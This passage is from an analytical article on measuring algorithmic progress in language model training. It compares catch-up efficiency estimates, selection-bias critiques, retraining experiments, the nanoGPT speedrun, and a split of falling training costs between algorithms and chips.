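| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Fitting compute and date together | not fixed in advance | 20-fold (7 to 40) |

These figures come from largely the same scores and compute estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. The 2.7-fold result is probably too low, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting one line through all of them attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. Sixfold is a reasonable middle estimate, but it is based on only twelve Llama models, and threefold or fifteenfold would fit the data almost as well.

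### Catching up with a model that already exists

A more direct approach is to choose a level of ability and track the least compute any developer has needed to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.) The researcher Aaron Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and test scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks.

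Scher set thresholds at every fifth point of the index, from 5 to 65. The series for each threshold consists of the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The slope of a line fitted to the series, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. Twelve thresholds had enough models to fit a line. The median fall was 16-fold a year, or a halving about every three months. Scher also averaged the falls, giving more weight to the thresholds that seemed most informative, and got 57-fold a year, rounded to 60 in the title.

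The individual slopes range from twofold a year at a score of 50 to 30,000-fold at a score of 45. The 30,000-fold figure is not a believable rate of improvement in methods. The series at 45 begins in February 2025 with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out a similar case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar ability and a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 244-million-fold over a year.

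A commenter on LessWrong, where the full post appeared, argued that the results depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both widely seen as models whose developers made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Scher also noted that the thresholds at 30, 35 and 40 gave 16- to 26-fold, although neither model was in those series. The commenter accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the fall in the weighted average was large for what was probably the effect of one model, and preferred the median.

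The median is the better figure. With Scher's slopes and weights, leaving out the threshold at 45 would cut the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold but hardly change the median. A similar direct comparison by Ho, Denain and colleagues gave a median of tenfold a year, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold. Taking other studies into account, Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Even the commenter thought threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

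"This kind of progress" is catch-up efficiency, the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. Efficiency at the frontier is instead how much more the leading developers can get from a given amount of compute than they could with their earlier methods. Measuring that properly would mean training a model with old methods and today's compute. Nobody does this, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did with the Llama families.

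Catch-up can be much faster because the follower knows that the ability is achievable, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the original, which had to exist first. Distillation therefore helps a follower much more than a developer trying to surpass the best existing model. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate for this reason, though their estimate with those models included was similar, at about fivefold a year.

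Scher's measure is more relevant to how soon a rival can match an existing model, and it should include distillation where the rival has access to the leader's outputs. It would be a mistake to use the 16-fold figure to predict how much better the leader's next model will be.

### Guessed compute, targeted tests and uncounted training

All of these estimates depend on compute figures that outsiders often have to guess. Errors matter most for catch-up estimates, because each series consists of the models with the least compute. A guess that is too low creates a false record and steepens the line, whereas a model whose compute is overestimated usually drops out of the series without distorting the trend. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year, largely because of wrong compute figures for a few models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Scher corrected the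 obvious errors, but any smaller ones that remain would also inflate the result.

Missing models can also distort the result. OpenAI's o1 would probably have been the first model in Grok 3's range, and may have used less compute, but the dataset has no good estimate of its compute. Including o1 at the start of the series would have made the fall less steep.

Developers also optimize their models for the benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing nine benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with ten whose results they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it is equivalent to roughly doubling compute at their value of k. This is far too small to explain several years of sixfold gains, but it could matter when comparing models released a year apart.

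Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for signs that models had seen the questions in the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. They checked whether models released after the competition did better on it than their scores on another mathematics test would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but again the difference could be chance. Such checks can detect when a model has memorised one test, but are much less able to show whether developers have become good at benchmark-style questions in general, which would make progress on real work look faster than it is.

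Post-training compute is even harder to account for, since developers publish so little about it. Scher's figures mostly cover pretraining alone. Scher believes post-training adds less than 10% for the vast majority of the models, but names Grok 4 as an exception. If developers move compute from pretraining to post-training, training will appear to need less compute when only pretraining is counted, even if the total hasn't changed.

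Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, raise a related problem. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, which implies that the training compute needed falls about 40-fold a year. But the newer model gets its score by reasoning at length. Although it is smaller, it costs about the same per token and uses so many more tokens that it is more expensive to run. Some of the expense has therefore moved from training to use, which matters more to a follower that has to serve millions of customers than to one that only wants to show it can match a score.

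### Holding compute fixed

If better methods make compute more effective, the best scores at a given amount of compute should rise over time. Zhang and colleagues tested this with several thousand open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve showing the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They used scores measured after post-training. They divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, and checked how many models from one period beat the curve fitted to the period before.

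The share of newer models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2% on four of the benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, difficult reasoning puzzles and reasoning about long stories. The main exception was competition mathematics, where newer models kept scoring above the old curve. The share also shifted on a test of following instructions, mostly in the first comparison.

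This is weak evidence against the fast rates in the other studies, because it comes from comparing neighbouring periods, most of which were only three months long. Three months of progress is equivalent to 1.3 times the compute at a rate of threefold a year, and to twice the compute at 16-fold a year. The models in the study differ in compute by far more than that, so the curve would barely move from one period to the next.

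The later results are harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues tested another 2,400 open-weight models, some from as late as March 2026, and found that the old curves still marked the upper limit of performance for most tasks. Mathematics was again the main exception, and the gains there came mostly from high-compute models. A year of rapid progress in general knowledge should have pushed newer models above the old curve for that task.

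Over longer periods, though, even scores on knowledge tests have risen at fixed compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which took about the same training compute but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to an algorithmic gain of two- to fivefold a year.

Comparisons by model size are common but can be misleading here. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the period of their data, the best score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 3% to 94% in mathematics. But developers now train small models on much more text, as DeepSeek did with V4-Flash. A recent 13-billion-parameter model has therefore often taken far more compute to train than an older one, which accounts for some of the rise.

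A single yearly rate therefore hides large differences between abilities. Even before post-training, models score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, so post-training can add little there, but in mathematics they start well below it. A follower with limited compute can probably match a leader's mathematics scores much sooner than its breadth of knowledge, and an index that weights mathematics and coding heavily will show faster catch-up than one that doesn't.

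### Compute and date rise together

A more basic problem with the statistical estimates is that later models usually have both better methods and more compute. A formula can separate the effects of the two only if they don't always increase together. If every developer had tripled its compute each year and nobody had trained a small model, researchers could attribute all the improvement to compute, or much of it to methods, and fit the record equally well.

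The most helpful models are therefore the unusual ones, such as small models from recent years, but creating more of them isn't easy. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a LessWrong discussion of the method, one participant notes that techniques for large models often do worse than older ones in small training runs. Few people try to get the best result from a tiny budget, so the small models on record may make compute look more necessary than it is.

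Developers also choose how much compute and data to use, and their choice may depend on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what this can do to the estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Their formula gives every developer in a given year methods of the same quality, which is plainly untrue. Whitfill considers the data term of the scaling law on its own and takes logarithms:

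ln L = ln B − β ln D − βht − βε

The new term, ε, is how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that year. Nobody can observe it, so the fit leaves it out. If developers with better methods tend to use less data, models with large datasets will tend to have worse methods. Extra data will then seem to help less than it does, and the estimate of β will be too small. As a result, the fit will attribute too much of the improvement to the passing of time and overstate the rate of progress, h.

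If developers with better methods tend to use more data, the estimated rate of progress is too low. Whitfill finds both this pattern and its opposite plausible. A firm with strong engineers may have both good methods and large datasets, but a firm with better methods may also be able to beat its rivals with less data. In simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 93% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the logarithm of the amount of data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

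Some evidence suggests that these estimates overstate algorithmic progress. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, Whitfill suggests as a first pass that this rate could be about nine times too high. Correcting for that would lengthen an 8-month halving time to 72 months. The compute needed for a given loss would then fall 1.12-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, which would mean that methods have improved more slowly than chips.

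The full correction is hard to believe. The direct comparisons with Megatron-LM and ALiBi, which don't use β, gave halving times of 12 to 17 months on the same kind of test. Whitfill also stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data. But a halving time of 12 to 17 months would still mean that the 8-month figure overstates the growth rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so a milder form of the criticism may well be right.

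*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), another forum post, lists three estimates with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues and covers pretraining. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the third is based on the falling price of running open-weight models. The three estimates measure different things, so their agreement is little evidence that any of them is right.

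Epoch AI's review of the evidence calls Whitfill's criticism potentially devastating, but still gives a best guess of about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The evidence for gains of at least a few-fold a year is fairly good, since several methods and individual comparisons point that way, but it is poor for any particular number. Data on more models of the same kind won't improve the estimate much, because their developers will also have chosen compute and methods together. Whitfill suggests that researchers could get around this by looking for cases in which something unrelated to a developer's methods changed how much compute it used, or by running experiments in which they assign the compute or the methods themselves.

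## Estimating algorithmic gains by retraining old and new methods

Researchers can avoid many of these statistical problems by training the models themselves. They train one model with an old method and another with a new one, using the same text, and record how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Because they choose the compute, it no longer rises with the date or depends on how good a developer's methods are. Repeating a frontier training run with outdated methods would be very expensive, so the published experiments use tiny models and leave out whatever is too hard to build. For example, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tested multi-headed attention, a standard part of current models, but not a full mixture of experts.

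Most of the later argument is about the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where C is the compute used with the old method and C/f(C) is the compute the new method needs to perform equally well. If f(10¹⁸) is 10, the new method needs 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the old method's performance at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

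Earlier studies mostly treated the gain as a single number, which is fine if f is the same at every C. If f varies with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and a measurement on a small model can't be applied to a large one.

### Changing one part at a time

The first experiments used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth of the number DeepSeek-V3 uses on each token. The researchers replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative one, retrained the model, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

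| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, as the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, as the function applied inside each block | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

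None of these reaches a factor of two, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. That product predicts that a "retro" transformer, with four of its parts returned to roughly their 2017 form, would need 3.55 times the compute of the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that led the field before transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for the transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

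The likely reason is that the parts of a recipe suit each other. An old component can hurt a modern model more than it hurt models of its own time, so removing parts one by one exaggerates what each contributed. The size of the shortfall is less certain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while a footnote gives 2.7 from individual training runs, which is closer to 3.55.

Some changes were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers took estimates of their gains from other studies: about 2-fold for mixtures of experts, at most 3-fold for better data and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these included, the total gain for small models is about 76-fold, while the 8-month halving time of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

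### Gains that grow with compute

To see where the rest might have come from, Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The retro and modern transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate. The LSTM fell further behind as compute increased, needing 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times to reach 4.4.

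The fitted curves show how this happens. For the LSTM and the retro transformer they are

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

retro transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

where 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer, and dividing by the transformer's compute gives the gain:

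gain = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1)

In this formula, C is the transformer's compute and its exponent is about 0.33, so the gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.72 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.77 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.14 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
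| 10²² | 2.73 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

The same two methods appear in every row. If a developer had adopted this transformer in 2017 and never improved it, but had raised its training compute 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, its advantage over the LSTM would have grown by 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6-fold, every year. Comparisons with the LSTM would therefore have shown steady algorithmic gains even though the method had not changed.

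The second scale-dependent change was a better way to divide compute between model size and data. The Kaplan rule of 2020 put most of any extra compute into more parameters. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 raises parameters and data about equally. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the formulas in the paper give a Kaplan model 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, and a Chinchilla model about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Following the Chinchilla rule, a model can match the Kaplan model's loss with 3.7 times less compute. Near 10²⁰ FLOP the two rules perform about equally well, which helps explain why nobody corrected the older one sooner.

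Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total gain at that budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the 2023 trend for notable models. They estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers trained by the Kaplan rule, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla, and 2.6-fold from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Because the factors multiply, the researchers use logarithms to compare their shares. By that measure, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total, and adding Chinchilla brings the share to 88%.

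The total is uncertain because it relies on extending the curves far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, and the reconstruction extends the curves to some 60,000 times more compute. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. If the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In their abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues reported 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure. The share from scale-dependent changes is more reliable than the total, since it hardly differs between the versions and stays above half when the researchers vary the exponents.

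The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and did very little of the same work on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both designs, but they accept that a more thorough search might find settings that make a large LSTM perform better.

Ho, whose 22,000-fold estimate the experiment tries to explain, gives the result "quite a bit of weight" in Epoch AI's review but calls the extrapolation heroic. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain. A commenter on LessWrong objected that Ho's dataset includes models of many sizes from after 2018, so if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should in principle have found no progress. In practice,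 compute and date rise together so closely in that data that the fit may not have separated their effects.

Other changes may depend on scale too. Gundlach and colleagues had counted mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, estimates too far apart to settle the size of the effect. Filtering training data may become less useful as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helped when compute was scarce and hurt when there was enough of it.

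### Why the yearly rate depends on the old method

Because some efficiency gains grow with scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline, even when every measurement is perfect. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts models that differ only in compute, each using more than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year. But they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, which uses every parameter for every token, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

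Both figures are correct. The first measures how much worse off developers would be if they had kept using LSTMs. For a company trying to match a recent leader, the relevant comparison is with the recipe the leader used. If both train the same kind of transformer, the follower saves nothing from the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs.

Another way to remove the effect is to hold compute fixed. According to Forethought, the paper's first version implied a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold along the historical rise in compute. Forethought spreads the 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a doubling about every 13 months, while Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Most of the gain at that scale still comes from one invention, the transformer, so a developer who already had transformers in 2018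 would have seen much slower progress.

### Better data or better models

All of these experiments kept the training text the same. Gundlach and colleagues allowed at most a factor of three for gains from data, partly because loss is a poor way to compare datasets. A model's loss depends on which text it has to predict, and a model trained on encyclopedia articles will score poorly on forum posts.

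In September 2026, two researchers compared data and models directly by scoring every model on the same ten benchmarks, which were fairly easy and mostly multiple choice. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, comes from a much larger crawl of the web, filtered by a classifier that predicts which pages will help a model most. The researchers trained every recipe on every collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run.

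At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. These gains average 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold per year.

The separate gains from data and the recipe multiply to 44-fold, but changing both together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, which is only about 15-fold over the six years. The researchers describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But equal steps in score need not be worth equal multiples of compute. The 15-fold total is the relevant one for estimating the cost of a training run.

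The tests favour some kinds of data. They consist largely of questions in ordinary English, and the newer collections select for clear, informative web pages. The Pile, which includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests cover little of what the Pile adds. A coding benchmark might have reversed that ranking. The results are also noisy. One later model recipe scored below GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP despite its lower loss, and each combination in the full grid was run only once.

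The small scale of these runs is a bigger limitation. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 330,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. A small model can store little knowledge, so the choice of training pages matters a lot. A large model can train on mediocre text without much harm, and may run short of text if the filter is too strict. The gain from data could therefore be smaller at the frontier. The gain from model recipes could be larger, because much of the work on them has gone into keeping big runs stable and handling long documents, which doesn't help a small run on short passages.

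Some of the apparent gain from better data comes from repeating the same text less. Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), points out that OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on about ten passes through the same text, 100 billion tokens in all. Karpathy later matched the largest GPT-2's score on one test with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered web pages, seen mostly once. OpenAI might have saved much of the extra compute by collecting more text of the same quality. Gundlach guesses that better quality alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four.

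Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data accounted for most of the progress, and described 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of bigger models and more data. But Millidge also saw signs that methods were starting to contribute more, including new designs from DeepSeek and Google. The source of a saving makes no difference to the cost of reaching a fixed ability in the year the saving arrives, but it does affect whether the saving will continue. Most of the collections in the 2026 experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how many times developers can filter it.

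### A race to train a small model

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that tracks improvements as people add them. Contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model as fast as they can to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed.

METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, examined the 77 records set from May 2024 to March 2026. The record training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. At $2.82 per chip-hour, the cost of a run fell from about $17 to 54 cents.

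This works out at more than sixfold a year, but most of the gain came from existing work rather than new inventions. METR, with help from an AI model, sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported from existing papers and software libraries gave a 6.7-fold gain, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0-fold, and ideas that originated in the contest gave 1.6-fold. The only new invention among the first 20 records was Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. About a third of the later records were inventions. Progress was also uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 before falling again.

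The early contestants were mostly catching up with published research, so it makes sense to spread the gain over the years since GPT-2. Gundlach does this and gets 1.6-fold a year for 2019 to 2026, holding the data fixed. This nearly matches the 1.58-fold from the retraining experiments at a similar scale, but the agreement is partly luck. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the experiments give a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only on this task and that the experiments missed some real innovations.

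Nearly all of the speedrun's gain came from doing fewer operations. Gundlach estimates that faster software contributed only about 1.1-fold, because the starting code was already well optimised in 2024. Software has mattered much more since 2019. METR cites an estimate by Whitfill that the time to train GPT-2 on fixed hardware has fallen 707-fold, which includes gains from switching to 16-bit numbers and computing attention faster. Whitfill's estimate of the yearly reduction in operations alone is still about the same as Gundlach's.

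The contest has limits as a guide to large models. Its record omits failed ideas, so it can't show how much work each gain took. Contestants also tune their code to one model size and one target. Gundlach found similar, though slightly smaller, gains when using the same methods to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is still small, so at least some of the methods carry over beyond the contest's model size.

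By autumn 2026 the record was 39.9 seconds. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, then cut it to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short runs of tokens. This single change made training about six times faster, roughly matching the gain from all the imported techniques in METR's tally. It is a clever way to reach the target loss, but part of the prediction now comes from lookup, and a sixfold gain here is no reason to expect one in a model that has to reason or write code. The contest may be becoming a poorer measure of training methods as the times fall.

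### What companies mean by progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes draws a more sceptical conclusion from much of this evidence. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning method, apart from the transformer and well-chosen settings for it, have probably given less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. Mixtures of experts account for a factor of two or three of that. Byrnes attributes the rest of the reported progress to old inventions that help more at larger scale, better data, faster software, and counting some gains twice.

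A company might train at 60% utilisation, then buy more chips and find that the extra traffic between them lowers utilisation to 40%. If its engineers rewrite the software and get back to 60%, they might well call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% utilisation has included that gain, and multiplying by 1.5 would count it twice. Such gains are also limited, since utilisation can't exceed 100%.

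Byrnes uses this to question Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that would compound to 16,000-fold, which seems far too much for changes to a design that has stayed broadly the same. But as a commenter pointed out, Amodei was guessing the current rate, and earlier rates may have been lower. Byrnes replied that the easy gains should have come early.

Byrnes acknowledges having no experience of training language models. After readers objected, Byrnes raised the estimate from 3–5-fold in the first version of the post to 10-fold. One reader listed 15 techniques from DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. A co-author of the paper agreed that these were important but replied that many came after the study's mid-2023 cutoff. The same reader's figures support Byrnes on utilisation, which stayed between 30% and 55% in large training runs from 2019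 to 2025.

The bigger gap is post-training. Byrnes treats reinforcement learning and long reasoning as real advances that don't fit into a measure of efficiency. But if a small model with reasoning can match a larger one without it, the saving in training compute can be measured. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth 10 times the pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost more to run. One gain of that size would equal all the improvement Byrnes allows for in the learning method since 2018. The sceptical reading is therefore much better supported for pretraining loss than for the abilities that customers pay for.

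Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale dependence does little to distort the figures companies use internally, because the distortion depends on which old method they compare with. Historical studies include methods as old as LSTMs, whereas a company probably compares its new model with its own methods from a few months or a year before, at close to current scale. Davidson is asking whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips, but the argument applies to any estimate of progress.

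Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. Some of that gain could be due to the larger scale. To remove the effect of scale, the company can train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold, and scale dependence had inflated the first figure by a third.

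The fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers suggest that this is a reasonable estimate for a bad case. With an exponent of 0.33, tripling the compute multiplies the measured gain by 3^0.33, or about 1.4, and that exponent is for the most strongly scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues found. A company that compares old and new methods every three months would see a distortion of around 10%. In a year with no new methods, it would correctly measure no progress, because the old and new recipes would be the same.

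This answers only one of Byrnes's objections. A company that compares recipes every few months can still credit its methods with gains that came from better data or from software for new chips. Davidson is also guessing about what companies do when he interprets rumours of tenfold yearly gains as measurements of this kind. He calls on the companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute, which they could make by training a model with their newest recipe on last year's compute budget.

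## Dividing the fall in cost between algorithms and chips

The question of whether algorithms or chips matter more in AI can refer to the falling cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability or to the rising performance of the best models. Better algorithms and cheaper computation contribute to both, but performance also rises because companies spend more each year. The same rate of algorithmic progress can therefore account for three-quarters of the fall in cost but only half of the rise in performance.

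### Shares of a product

In the earlier example, the FLOP needed fall 3-fold in a year and the dollars per FLOP fall 1.4-fold, so a $100 million training run costs $23.8 million a year later. If we count the improvement in algorithms first, it cuts the cost to $33.3 million and accounts for 87.5% of the saving. If we count the improvement in chips first, it cuts the cost to $71.4 million, and algorithms account for 62.5% of the saving. Both improve over the same year, so there is no reason to prefer either order.

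Logarithms avoid the problem because they turn a product into a sum, and the order of a sum doesn't matter:

algorithms' share = ln 3 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.4) = 1.099 ÷ 1.435 = 77%

With the 6-fold yearly fall that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated from benchmark scores, the share is 84%. Other rates give these shares for algorithms:

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Dollars per FLOP fall 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold |
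|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 64% | 58% | 42% |
| 3-fold | 81% | 77% | 63% |
| 6-fold | 87% | 84% | 74% |
| 16-fold | 91% | 89% | 81% |

The 1.6-fold rate comes from small models trained on fixed data, and the 16-fold rate is the median for catching up with an existing model. The 1.9-fold column is for a developer that moves to shorter number formats as well as newer chips. Although the algorithmic rates differ tenfold, algorithms account for more than half of the fall in cost in every case but one. The main challenge to this result is Whitfill's argument that the statistical estimates are biased. With the full correction, which is hard to believe, algorithms would improve only 1.12-fold a year and their share would drop to 25%.

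Percentage shares stop being useful when one factor raises the cost. H100 rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. If rents rose that much in a year when algorithms improved 3-fold, the cost of reaching a given ability would fall 2.2-fold, and the algorithms' share of the fall would be 141%. That figure is correct, but giving the two factors separately is clearer.

### GPT-2 in 2019 and 2026

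The best-documented case is GPT-2, whose training cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, credits chips, software, algorithms and data but doesn't say how much each contributed. The published figures are enough for a rough estimate.

The *Leaderboard* for nanochat, Karpathy's training project, calculates the 2019 training cost as $43,008, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units running for 168 hours at $8 per unit-hour. The January 2026 run took 10,949 seconds on eight H100s and cost $73 at about $3 per chip-hour. Both figures use list prices and exclude failed runs and staff.

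The 2026 run's logged compute was 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI never published a compute figure for GPT-2, the 2019 model, but Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, assumes that it trained on 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. With 1.5 billion parameters, the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Utilisation can then be calculated from this total, the training hours and the TPU v3's peak speed, which Gundlach also gives.

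| | GPT-2 (2019) | nanochat (January 2026) | Saving | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit-hour | $8 | $3 | 2.7-fold | 15% |
| 16-bit peak per second | 420 trillion | 989 trillion | 2.4-fold | 13% |
| Utilisation | 11% | 50% | 4.5-fold | 24% |
| FLOP needed | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21-fold | 48% |

Cheaper and faster chips together cut the cost 6.3-fold. This is a 30% annual improvement in price-performance, the same as Rahman's long-run rate. The number of FLOP needed fell about 1.5-fold a year.

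The last two rows are much less certain than the first two. Gundlach thinks the number of passes through the text, and so the FLOP, could be three times higher or lower. If GPT-2 took three times as much computation, the saving in FLOP would be 62-fold, but OpenAI's utilisation would have been 33% and the saving from utilisation only 1.5-fold. The product of the two savings is about 94-fold whatever the FLOP figure, because it depends only on the hours and the peak speeds. The split between chip prices and speeds (about 29% of the fall) and FLOP and utilisation together (71%) is therefore more certain.

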